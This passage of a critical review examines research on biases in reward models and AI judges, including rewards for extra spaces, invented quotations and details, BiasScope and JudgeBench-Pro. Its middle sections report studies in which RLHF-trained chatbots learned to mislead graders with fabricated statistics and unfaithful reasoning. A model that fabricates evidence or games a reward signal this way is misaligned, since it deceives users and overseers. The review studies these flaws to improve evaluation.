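The effect is clearly positive on 11 topics, unclear on two and negative on seven. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the effect on common misconceptions would also be unclear. The largest effect in either direction is the penalty for workplace emails.

According to the abstract, the model "often mistakenly favors responses with redundant spacing". That is true of about half the topics, but the average of the 20 figures is +0.07, so the model has no general preference for extra spaces. A test of triple spaces on an even mixture of these topics would have shown almost no effect, and would have missed both a reward of more than 2 points and a penalty of more than 3. This is a good reason to retest a finding on other topics before describing it as general.

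Extra spaces raise the reward most when users want agreement or an opinion, and lower it most when they want a piece of work or an explanation. Some of the penalties make sense. An email with triple spaces would need tidying before it was sent, and stray spaces can break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together. One exception to the pattern is creative writing, which is also meant to be used as it stands, but where the spaces raised the reward by 0.82.

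Nobody has established why any of this happens. Unusual spacing may make a text harder for the reward model to process, which would pull all rewards towards the middle, so that weak answers gain and good ones lose. Two of the three printed examples for politics fit this explanation, since they start from answers that decline to give an opinion. But during the search, typos and doubled words, which also garble a text, didn't raise the reward on the same topic. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the samples were small. Plotting the gain from the spaces against the reward of the original answer would be a simple check. Wang and colleagues leave the question to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

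Earlier work had shown that reward models react to spacing and other superficial changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the questions and answers of a standard test in 28 ways, one of which put spaces around every punctuation mark. The ten leading reward models they tested, including earlier ones from Skywork, ranked answers less accurately across the alterations. Both answers in a pair got the same spaces, so the experiment measured whether the ranking stayed the same when it should have, and could not reveal a preference for spaces.

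As a remedy, Wu and colleagues also tried penalising a reward model during training for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat questions, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9, and it helped with alterations that were nothing like paraphrases. It might therefore reduce the effect of triple spaces too, but that would need to be tested separately.

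### An editor who said "That's false"

The unsourced quotation came from questions about plausible events that never happened. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper called the Continental Times corrected an opinion poll on its website but not in print. In the original answer, the assistant says it can't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The rewriter kept that sentence and added one quoting the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", as saying, "That's false."

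The quotation is false evidence and contradicts the sentence before it. The rewriter copied the words "That's false" from the description of the attribute, where they appear as an example. In another pair, the rewriter attributed the chatbot's own refusal to a game studio, so the answer quotes the studio as saying that it cannot verify information about its own game. The reward model still scored answers with such quotations higher on average.

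Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering invented details in general. They wrote it before seeing the test results, so they couldn't have fitted the attribute to those results. Adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice as much as the quotation did. A gap that size means the reward model would choose the version with invented details about 93% of the time, while the judge preferred it in only 15.6% of pairs.

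For this test, the researchers also told the rewriter to preserve whether the answer refused or complied. This makes it less likely that the reward model was favouring any answer over a bare refusal, although the extra length could still have contributed. Because the instruction changed, 2.52 isn't exactly comparable with the quotation's smaller effect. Wang and colleagues print no example pairs for the broader attribute, so readers can't judge how natural the edits were.

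It is unclear whether the reward model favours invention or just specific detail. When a user asks about an event that never happened, any specific details about it have to be invented, so a general preference for specific answers would look like a preference for fabrication. On questions about real events, the same preference would often be useful. A test could separate the two explanations by adding true details to some answers about real events and false details to others. If both raised the reward equally, the fault would be that the reward model doesn't distinguish true details from false ones. The effect on training could be much the same, because a chatbot that lacked the answer would still get a higher reward for making one up.

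The preference may not cover every kind of invention, either. Pretending to have run a search is also a fabrication, but it failed the final test on the same topic. So "invented details" may still not be quite the right description.

### Why a search finds a narrow version of a wide bias

Wang and colleagues warn that an attribute that passes every test may be a special case of a more general bias, or may only tend to accompany it. They don't consider such attributes false positives, because the measured preference is real. But they recommend reading the descriptions and example pairs at the end of a search instead of accepting the descriptions as worded.

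The design of the search makes narrow descriptions likely. The proposing model works from a handful of answers and must name small, separate features, so it may pick out a quotation where a person would notice dishonesty. Each rewriter must then make the smallest possible edit, which is easier for a quotation than for a general tendency to make things up. Narrow wording also makes it easier for the rewriters to agree. Each mutation starts from an attribute that already works, and a variation on a quotation is often another kind of quotation.

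A developer who took this description literally when fixing the reward model could add training pairs that penalise unsourced quotations from officials, and the model might go on rewarding invented dates, statistics and eyewitnesses. The description of the triple spaces identifies the feature exactly but omits the topics on which it helps, so a developer relying on it might penalise the spaces on every topic. That would make no sense for emails, where the reward model already penalises them heavily.

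### Convincing without being correct

The preference for invented details may come from a wider preference for answers that sound certain. Fein and colleagues tested for this wider preference in five reward models, including the one that Wang and colleagues searched. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some wrong answers. All five models significantly preferred the wrong answers without the warning, even though a warning makes a wrong answer less harmful. When the correct answer carried the warning, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. This fits the idea that the reward model undervalues an honest "I can't verify that", but it doesn't replicate the finding about fabrication, because these answers contained no invented evidence.

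Chatbots trained on such rewards might learn to persuade instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a chatbot with a reward model. In one task, a chatbot read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The graders had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, the chatbot wrote programs, and graders had ten minutes to find out whether they worked.

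Training raised the graders' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The graders were also fooled more often. On the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model. For programs, where the reward came from passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

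The chatbot had also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained chatbot backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics presented as quotations, and a grader wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Answers much like this one earned extra reward in the Skywork search.

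However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and found serious problems with the story task. The reward model never saw the story, and the chatbot saw only the beginning, which in roughly 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and instead learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer chatbot and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

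The missing text was only part of the explanation. With the newer chatbot and the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human graders. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but object that the original experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in a normal training setup.

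The flaw in the experiment on invented details shows what can happen when a scorer has no way to check an answer, which is often the case for reward models. Skywork's model receives only the prompt and the answer, so when a user asks about an obscure video game patch or a correction in a local newspaper, it has nothing to check a quotation against. Supplying the full story solved much of the problem in the reading task, but for many real questions a developer has no such text to supply.

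The same weakness can affect the reasoning that chatbots write before an answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to produce intermediate steps that a reward model rates as sound but that have no real connection to the final answer. Those reward models scored each step as well as the result, so checking more of the text did not by itself prevent the fabrication.

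## BiasScope: dozens of named biases in AI judges

An AI judge, unlike a reward model, can give reasons for its verdicts. BiasScope, which Lai and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, searches for biases using the reasons judges give for mistaken verdicts. It found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open judges.

Lai and colleagues test each candidate bias on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is right and the other is subtly wrong, so the test doesn't need a reference judge. If a judge picks the wrong answer more often after a rewriter adds a feature to that answer, the rewrite has misled the judge, but it is harder to show that the named feature was the cause.

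### From a mistake to a named bias

The search starts with a library of seven known biases. Three concern length, position and emotional tone. The others concern appeals to authority ("studies show"), the mention of a famous model's name, a note that somebody has polished the answer, and a correct conclusion that distracts from bad reasoning. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had already measured 12 biases from a fixed list. BiasScope lets the list grow, in rounds of six steps:

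1. For each pair in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, the search picks a bias from the library at random. A teacher model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer to reflect that bias but keeps its final conclusion.
2. The judge compares the rewritten answer with the better one and writes down its reasoning. The search keeps the cases in which the judge chose wrongly.
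3. The judge explains each wrong choice again, in more depth.
4. The teacher reads the question, both answers and the explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias.
5. The teacher compares the new biases with each other and with the library, and merges those that are too similar.
6. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answer in every JudgeBench pair. If the judge's error rate is higher than on the unedited pairs, the candidate joins the library.

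The search ends when a round adds no new biases, or after four rounds. The extra explanation in step 3 helped only a little, raising the count from 25 to 27 biases for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another. A judge's explanations may not reflect its real reasons, but the search uses them only to guess at possible biases.

The teacher's instructions probably influence those guesses. The teacher is asked about a "cognitive bias", which may be why so many of the names come from psychology, such as "confirmation bias" and "moral licensing". The instructions also give length bias as a worked example, the kind of hint that Wang and colleagues took care to avoid.

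### Between 14 and 48 biases per judge

The last two columns of error rates in this table are averages over all the biases that passed for that judge.

| Judge | Biases | Error rate, unedited | Error rate, rewritten | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
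| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The error rate rises by an average of 6.9 points across the seven judges. This average includes only the candidate biases that raised the error rate, so it would be above zero even if none of the biases were real.

The smallest judge has the most biases but the smallest average rise in error rate. Before any edits, it picked the wrong answer 48.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Lai and colleagues suggest that random guessing can mask the effect of a bias. But a judge that can't tell which answer is right has little to offset a preference for an attractive feature, so a strong preference should push its error rate well above 50%. The rate averaged only 53.1% across 48 biases.

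Lai and colleagues also conclude that stronger judges are less affected by biases, because the count falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the Qwen2.5 models get larger. But the average rise gets larger with model size, from 4.5 to 4.7 to 10.1 points. The count may also fall because a better judge makes fewer mistakes, which leaves the teacher fewer cases to name biases from. A separate experiment supports this explanation, because quadrupling the number of answer pairs in another dataset raised the count after one round from 12 to 27 for Mistral-7B and from 11 to 21 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

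The count also depends on the teacher. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the judge, Qwen2.5-72B found 29 biases, while two newer open models from OpenAI found 19 and 9. Lai and colleagues argue that the teachers aren't introducing false biases, because the weakest teacher should then have introduced the most, and it found the fewest. But a stronger teacher may also be better at making any wrong answer convincing, which would produce the same pattern.

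### What the judges seemed to favour

Lai and colleagues' two main examples are novelty bias, a preference for new or unusual information even when it is no better, and exact match bias, a preference for answers that repeat the wording of a source or reference over others that are just as correct. The list for the smallest judge also includes formality bias, a preference for sophisticated language where the question doesn't call for it, and fictional information bias, which resembles the Skywork model's preference for invented details.

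Actionability bias, also on that list, is a preference for answers that promise something the chatbot can't do, such as adding a reminder to a calendar. RewardBench contains a similar pair, which Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed to 21 AI judges and seven people in *JudgeProfile*. A user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. One answer offers instructions for setting an alarm, and the other promises to give the reminder. The first answer is labeled as better in RewardBench, but 11 of the 21 judges and four of the seven people chose the second. So some of the "mistakes" the teacher explains are choices many people would make too, which is a good reason to test the candidates again on questions with correct answers.

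Lai and colleagues give error rates for individual biases only for Qwen3-8B, so there is no figure for formality or exact match. Novelty is on Qwen3-8B's list of biases but has no figure either. The rises below are relative to the judge's error rate on the unedited pairs in the same round.

| Bias | Preference or tendency, as the teacher defined it | Error rate | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
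| Elaboration | More detail, even if it adds nothing | 46.8% | 10.1 |
| Educational | More educational and detailed answers | 46.7% | 10.1 |
| Accuracy | Answers that look precise or detailed, even if wrong | 46.4% | 9.7 |
| Educational value | Detailed explanations over short, direct answers | 45.7% | 9.0 |
| Explanation | Explanations that add little | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| Length | Longer (or shorter) answers | 43.5% | 6.8 |
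| Confirmation | Information that fits existing beliefs | 42.7% | 6.1 |
| Information | More information, even if unhelpful or unsafe | 42.3% | 5.6 |
| Actionable information | Practical steps over caution | 41.8% | 5.2 |
| Numerical | Making arithmetic errors or favouring wrong results | 41.3% | 4.2 |
| Formatting | A familiar layout | 40.5% | 3.9 |
| Action | Specific advice over cautious guidance | 40.5% | 3.8 |
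| Stereotype | Correcting a stereotype instead of answering | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Moral licensing | Treating good behaviour as an excuse for bad | 37.1% | 0.4 |

Length was one of the seven starting biases, so only 13 of the 14 are new.

### Two or three answers in 620

A bias passes if it raises the error rate at all, so moral licensing passed at 37.1% against 36.7%, a difference of two or three answers in about 620. Qwen3-8B's error rate on the unedited pairs also changed between rounds, from 36.7% in the first to 36.6% in the second and 37.1% in the third and fourth. Moral licensing would have failed with the same result in either of the last two rounds.

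Changes that carry no information can also alter a judge's verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) swapped the order of the two answers in 534 JudgeBench pairs, which reversed the verdict in 37% of pairs for Qwen3-8B and 40% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. No verdict changed when they repeated 100 pairs in the same order, so rerunning a judge on identical input doesn't reveal this instability. If a meaningless rewrite reversed only 10% of the verdicts on JudgeBench, equally often in each direction, the error rate would still typically move by about 1.3 points, three times the rise that was enough for moral licensing to count as a bias.

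Two separate samples of 620 pairs would have to differ by about 5.4 points to be significant at the 0.05 level, and eight of the 14 rises are larger than that. This threshold is only a rough guide, because BiasScope uses the same questions before and after rewriting. Smaller rises would probably be significant in a paired test, but that would require the individual verdicts. A full test would also need to correct for the number of candidates.

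Small rises can also occur because a rewrite accidentally turns a wrong answer into a right one. The judge may then choose that answer for good reason, but BiasScope will count the choice as an error. To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two OpenAI models, to check whether the two answers in each pair reached the same conclusion. The conclusions matched in 6.6% of the unedited pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. The extra 1.9 points can't explain a rise of 10 points, but they could account for the rises attributed to both moral licensing and stereotype bias.

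### Labels that overlap or contradict each other

The five largest rises in the table come from labels about detail or explanation, and the merging step kept "educational" and "educational value" as separate biases. Such features can overlap closely, as an example from Cao and colleagues shows. They had their 21 judges compare answers on 87 attributes, one at a time. For two answers about how to become a morning person, at least 19 judges picked the same answer as more specific, more detailed, more informative, broader and wordier. A judge biased towards only one of these qualities would seem to favour them all.

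Other labels contradict each other. The smallest judge supposedly prefers both simple and complex explanations, both concise and elaborate answers, and both new and familiar solutions. Each preference might hold in a different context, just as the Skywork model rewards triple spaces on some topics and penalises them on others. But if making a wrong answer simpler and making it more complex both raise the error rate, the cause may be something the two rewrites share.

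Under the rewriting instructions, the teacher must leave the final answer unchanged but may adjust the rest for "clarity, persuasiveness, and alignment with the specified bias". Each rewrite may therefore make the wrong answer more convincing, whichever bias is specified. Giving the teacher the same instructions without naming a bias would be a simple control, but Lai and colleagues report no such test.

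The results for Qwen3-8B provide a partial substitute. For moral licensing and stereotype bias, the teacher had the same instructions and errors hardly rose, so rewriting alone probably doesn't raise this judge's errors by 10 points. The comparison is imperfect because a solution to a mathematics problem leaves little room for moral licensing, so the teacher may have changed those answers less.

Some labels describe writing habits or errors rather than a judge's preferences. Repetition bias is a habit of repeating oneself when writing. The teacher used "algorithm misidentification bias" for an error in which the judge mistook two programs for versions of the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, when both used a different method. Numerical bias is mostly a tendency to miscalculate, and it's unclear what a rewriter would add to an answer to express that. Rewrites for this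 bias still raised the error rate by 4.2 points, which again suggests that rewriting itself has some effect.

The search also edits only wrong answers, so it can't separate a preference for explanations from a failure to notice errors. If a judge favours explanations, adding them to correct answers should make it choose those answers more often. If its choices don't change, the explanations are probably misleading it by hiding the mistakes in the wrong answers.

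### Starting from social biases

Lai and colleagues also ran one round on three judges with the seven starting biases replaced by five social ones, which concerned gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes, pronouns, dominant cultures and personal names. The resulting biases were again mostly about detail, complexity and confidence, with a few about morality. The strangest was "speciesism", a label the teacher model applied after Mistral-7B treated a pufferfish as unfit for public office.

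Lai and colleagues take this as some evidence that social biases have little effect on AI judges. But the search reports only biases that aren't already in its library, so it couldn't have reported the five it started with. Lai and colleagues don't give error rates for those five either. JudgeBench is also poorly suited to finding social biases, because a person's name or gender rarely matters in a logic puzzle or programming task.

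Length bias turned up for all three judges, even though it wasn't in the new starting library. The teacher probably copied it from the worked example in its instructions rather than discovering it independently, since each definition matches that example word for word.

### Cutting the answers to equal length

Many of the labels concern detail, so much of the effect could come from the familiar preference for longer answers. The teacher is instructed to keep each answer about as long as the original unless the bias concerns length. As a check, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length and had two judges compare the pairs again. They used RewardBench because cutting answers could interfere too much with the questions in JudgeBench. Lengths are averages in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

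| Version of the worse answer | LLaMA-3.1-8B: error rate | Length | Mistral-7B: error rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| Same, then cut | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Rewritten with length bias only | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| Same, then cut | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

Despite the instructions, the answers with various biases were almost a third longer than the originals. They raised the two error rates by 21.5 and 20.0 points. After the cut, the rises were 3.0 and 1.4 points, about a tenth of the earlier effect. Lai and colleagues stress that some of the effect survived, and conclude that longer answers are not the key to the rise in errors. But the figures are at least as consistent with length being the main cause.

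The check doesn't prove that conclusion either, because cutting off the end of an answer changes more than its length. The cut may remove the answer's conclusion or the feature the teacher added, and it leaves a text that stops abruptly. A judge could reject the answer for any of these reasons, so the features may account for more than 2.2 points.

When answers were rewritten only for length, the judges chose them less often than the unedited originals, by about 2.5 points on average. The cut answers with various biases misled the judges more often than the length-only answers did, by 3.3 and 6.2 points. Part of that difference may come from heavier cuts, because the length-only answers had lost more than half of their text and the others less than a third.

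A better method would have the teacher write two versions of each answer at the same length, one with the feature and one without, so that nothing would need cutting.

Length may matter less on JudgeBench, where Lai and colleagues measured the 6.9-point rise. Elaboration raised Qwen3-8B's errors there by 10.1 points, and length bias raised them by 6.8, but the difference could be due to chance. Lai and colleagues don't report how long the rewritten JudgeBench answers were for each bias.

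### A benchmark made of one model's mistakes

Lai and colleagues then built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten of the biases found in the smallest judge. They rewrote each of the 620 wrong answers in ten ways, producing 6,200 variants, and kept the 1,341 that fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, regardless of which answer came first. Four researchers checked the pairs and removed 163 in which both answers reached the same result, which left 1,178. The wrong answers in this final set are only 8.4% longer than the originals.

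| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average error rate is 25.9 points higher on the new test, and three of the five judges did worse than guessing. That doesn't mean these biases affect most of GPT-4o's verdicts, because the filter kept only the 22% of variants that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. A test made up of one model's mistakes tends to be hard for similar models, whatever caused the mistakes.

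Many of the mistakes may not have come from the rewriting, because judges get some JudgeBench questions wrong even without edits. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 63% of pairs. The four judges they tested were wrong on 31% to 40% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same. Qwen3-8B was therefore wrong in both orders on roughly 19% to 25% of the unedited pairs, a range that includes the 22% of variants kept by the JudgeBench-Pro filter.

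The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3-32B is larger and should make fewer mistakes on unedited pairs, and because the judges' instructions differed. Still, a filter like this could keep a large share of those items even if the biases had no effect. Lai and colleagues say they verified by hand that bias caused the mistakes. But the 163 pairs with matching results account for all the removals at this stage, so it seems nobody rejected a pair because its question was simply hard.

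GPT-4o's error rate of 74.7% is much worse than guessing, so something must have made it favor the wrong answers. The added features could be the cause, but a judge can also favor an unedited wrong answer that is based on a common misconception. It would help to know the judges' error rates on the unedited versions of the 1,178 pairs, which Lai and colleagues don't report, and on all 6,200 variants before the filter. The error rates on all the variants would also be a fairer test of their suggestion that a search that takes little compute on a small judge can find biases that matter in large ones.

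The results for Doubao, ByteDance's model, show how much the difficulty depends on the judge. Its error rate on logical reasoning fell from 5.3% on the original test to 2.0% on the one meant to be harder, while its error rate on mathematics rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and no newer model seems to have a published score on JudgeBench-Pro. On the original JudgeBench, some newer judges do much better. Cao and colleagues report that Kimi-K3 was right on 93.5% of a held-out quarter of the pairs they used, Qwen3.6-27B on 90.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 71.4%. These scores don't show whether the biases persist, because a judge that rarely makes mistakes on the unedited questions may still be misled by the edited ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests 12 biases from a fixed list, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, itself from early 2025, and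 the reward model that Wang and colleagues searched were still highly susceptible to several of them.

### Training judges to resist the biases

Lai and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases through training. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and had the teacher add the discovered biases to the worse answers. They then trained two of the judges on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. This method makes a model more likely to write the better answer in each pair and less likely to write the worse one, so any effect on how it judges other answers is indirect.

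| Error rate on RewardBench | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| After training on the original pairs | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| After training on the rewritten pairs | 13.3% | 20.3% |

The rewritten pairs gave much better results than the original ones, but mainly because training on the original pairs made both judges worse. Compared with no training, the improvement is only about one point. (Mistral-7B's error rate before training is 14.3% here but 34.7% in the length check, on the same dataset, so the two experiments probably scored it differently.)

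Lai and colleagues tested the trained judges on RewardBench, where they had found the biases, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit extends to other questions. They also didn't compare these judges with ones trained on answers that the teacher had only made longer. If those judges did just as well, the benefit would come from learning not to favor longer answers, and the dozens of named biases would have added nothing.

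Most of the improvement came from reasoning questions, on which Mistral-7B's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1% and LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 22.2% to 18.1%. Both judges did worse on safety questions after training. Mistral-7B's error rate rose from 13.6% to 20.2%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 13.5% to 15.4%. Several of the named biases are preferences for practical detail over caution, so training against them should have helped most on safety questions.

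## Extracting what drives AI judges from thousands of their decisions

Wedgwood and colleagues collected judges' verdicts on 27,734 ordinary pairs of answers and measured which differences between the answers correlated with winning. This avoids the need to guess at a judge's biases and then write answers that test the guesses, both of which BiasScope depends on a teacher model to do.

The pairs come from three public collections of human choices. In LMArena, website visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators discuss questions of values with chatbots and pick the answers they prefer. Wedgwood and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because most of those verdicts would depend on correctness, which their method probably couldn't detect.

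Three judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) then chose between the same answers. They agreed with the human choice on 68% to 70.5% of pairs, but with each other on about 82%. Noise in the human votes probably explains some of that gap, but the judges may also share preferences that people don't have.

### Turning a pair of answers into a few features

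An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wedgwood and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers for each answer. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's mostly cancels what the two answers have in common, such as their topic, and leaves a list that represents how they differ. The individual numbers in that list have no readable meaning.

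A sparse autoencoder searches for readable differences by learning a fixed set of features, each a direction in the space of possible differences. It has to rebuild each pair's difference from only a few features, so it does best when every feature captures something that recurs in many pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) had already used sparse autoencoders to study human choices, and Wedgwood and colleagues adopt much of its method.

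Here is a made-up case with three numbers instead of 1,536. The difference between two answers is (0.8, −0.6, 0.1), and the network has four features but may use only one per pair. It multiplies the difference by each feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products:

| Feature | Direction | Total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses lists | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Has a warm tone | (0, 1, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
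| Mentions costs | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gives practical steps instead of sympathy | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The network keeps the total furthest from zero and rebuilds the difference as 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6, 0). The result is off by 0.1 in the last coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. Using "uses lists" alone would have given a squared error of 0.37. Swapping the two answers would turn 1.0 into −1.0, so the sign shows which answer has more of the feature. Wedgwood and colleagues' network has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

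The features come without names, so GPT-5.1 read the five pairs with the most extreme values for each feature and described how the answers differed. To test each description, GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each held-out pair fitted it better, and 18 of the 32 features passed. But the held-out pairs also had large values, so the test covers only clear cases, while the later estimates use every pair in which the feature is active. Movva and colleagues used a harder test, with 300 pairs drawn at random from all the active ones.

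The network takes only the answers as input, not the judges' internals. Its features therefore describe how answers differ, and a feature can predict a verdict even if it played no part in the judge's decision.

### Readable features or accurate predictions

Wedgwood and colleagues compared this network with four other ways of extracting 32 features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the differences vary most, but it describes every pair with all 32 features. Another method trains a larger autoencoder with 128 features and keeps the 32 that best predict a judge's verdicts. The other two train a small neural network to predict the verdicts, then apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to one of its last layers.

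The table uses the AUC to measure how well the features predict the judge's choices. The AUC is the chance that a regression on the features gives answer A a higher probability in a pair where the judge chose A than in a pair where it chose B, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Reliable descriptions, out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
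| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 features selected | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Verdict-trained network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Verdict-trained network, then autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The plain sparse autoencoder gives by far the most readable features and is almost as accurate as PCA. But its improvement over guessing is only 35% to 47% of that achieved by the networks trained on verdicts, even counting its 14 features without a reliable description. The named preferences therefore account for less than half of what is predictable about these judges.

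Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the judges' preferences depend on the differences in a strongly nonlinear way, which a simple weighted sum cannot capture. But the verdict-trained networks had two other advantages, because they received the prompt as well as the answers and learned from the verdicts themselves. The appendix mentions a plain regression on the same inputs, which would help separate these explanations, but gives no score. The researchers also split the data into training and test sets twice, once for the networks and once for the AUC, and don't say whether the two splits matched. If they didn't, the networks were trained on most of the test pairs, and their scores are too high.

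Neither column of the comparison shows whether a method finds the right features, because nobody has a complete list of what these judges prefer. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, built a test in which the list is known. They generated 200 cover letters for a security engineering job and planted 16 relevant qualities in them, such as years of experience. A language model compared pairs of letters and described how they differed. A statistical model then estimated each letter's score on each quality, allowing for the language model's tendency to cite some qualities more readily and to favour the letter in one position. This method recovered all the planted qualities, whereas a language model asked to read the whole set, or samples of it, missed some and merged others. A similar test with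 biases planted in a judge would show how many of them the sparse autoencoder misses.

### What the judges favoured

To measure the effect of a feature, Wedgwood and colleagues take the pairs in which it is active and fit this formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βD + γx)))

D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does, and x is the difference in their lengths. The win-rate difference is the average change in P when D goes from 0 to 1. For example, if α were −0.2 and β were 0.4, P would rise from 45% to 55% for answers of equal length, a win-rate difference of 10 points. The win-rate difference compares having more of the feature with having less, so the answer with more is only 5 points above 50%.

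The main text describes the estimates as holding the other features constant, but the formula in the appendix controls only for length. The estimates for overlapping features can therefore include the same effect.

| Feature or tendency | Judges compared with people | Known before? |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfils a possibly sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude about 4 points lower, the others close to people | Yes |
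| Fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | Claude and GPT-5.1 about 6 points lower | Yes |
| Takes a personal stance without mentioning AI limitations | Only Claude is against it | Related to refusals |
| Concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty | All three judges favour it, people don't | No |
| Personal growth, challenge and resilience instead of emotions, empathy or spirituality | Judges and people are all against it, judges by at least 7 points more | No |
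| Comes from an OpenAI model | GPT-5.1 prefers it 12 points more often | Yes |
| Appears second | Chosen 61.2% of the time by Claude, 53.1% by GPT-5.1 and 52.1% by Gemini, against 50% by people | Yes |

All three judges share the two new preferences, for concreteness and for emotional or empathetic framing. They vary most on refusals and disclaimers, where Claude differs from the other two on two of the three features.

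These effects are modest. A feature active in an eighth of the pairs leaves about 3,500 to analyse, so the measured gap between a judge and people has a 90% margin of error of very roughly ±3 points. Claude's 4-point gap on sensitive requests is barely outside that margin. The order of the answers had a larger effect. Moving an answer from first place to second raised the chance that Claude chose it by 22.4 points, from 38.8% to 61.2%, so Claude's verdict depended on the order in at least 22% of pairs. The order was random, so it can't have created the other findings, but it makes them harder to detect.

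Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that refusals explain part of GPT-5.1's preference for OpenAI's answers. The feature about harmful requests was active in about 25% of the cases in which GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't. But four of the 32 features are active in each pair, so an average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs anyway. The explanation also works only if the OpenAI answer was usually the one that refused, and the feature being active doesn't establish that.

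### Legal and academic advice on Reddit

GPT-5.1 also judged 10,418 pairs of replies from two Reddit forums, one about legal problems and one about academic life. Users' votes served as the measure of human preference.

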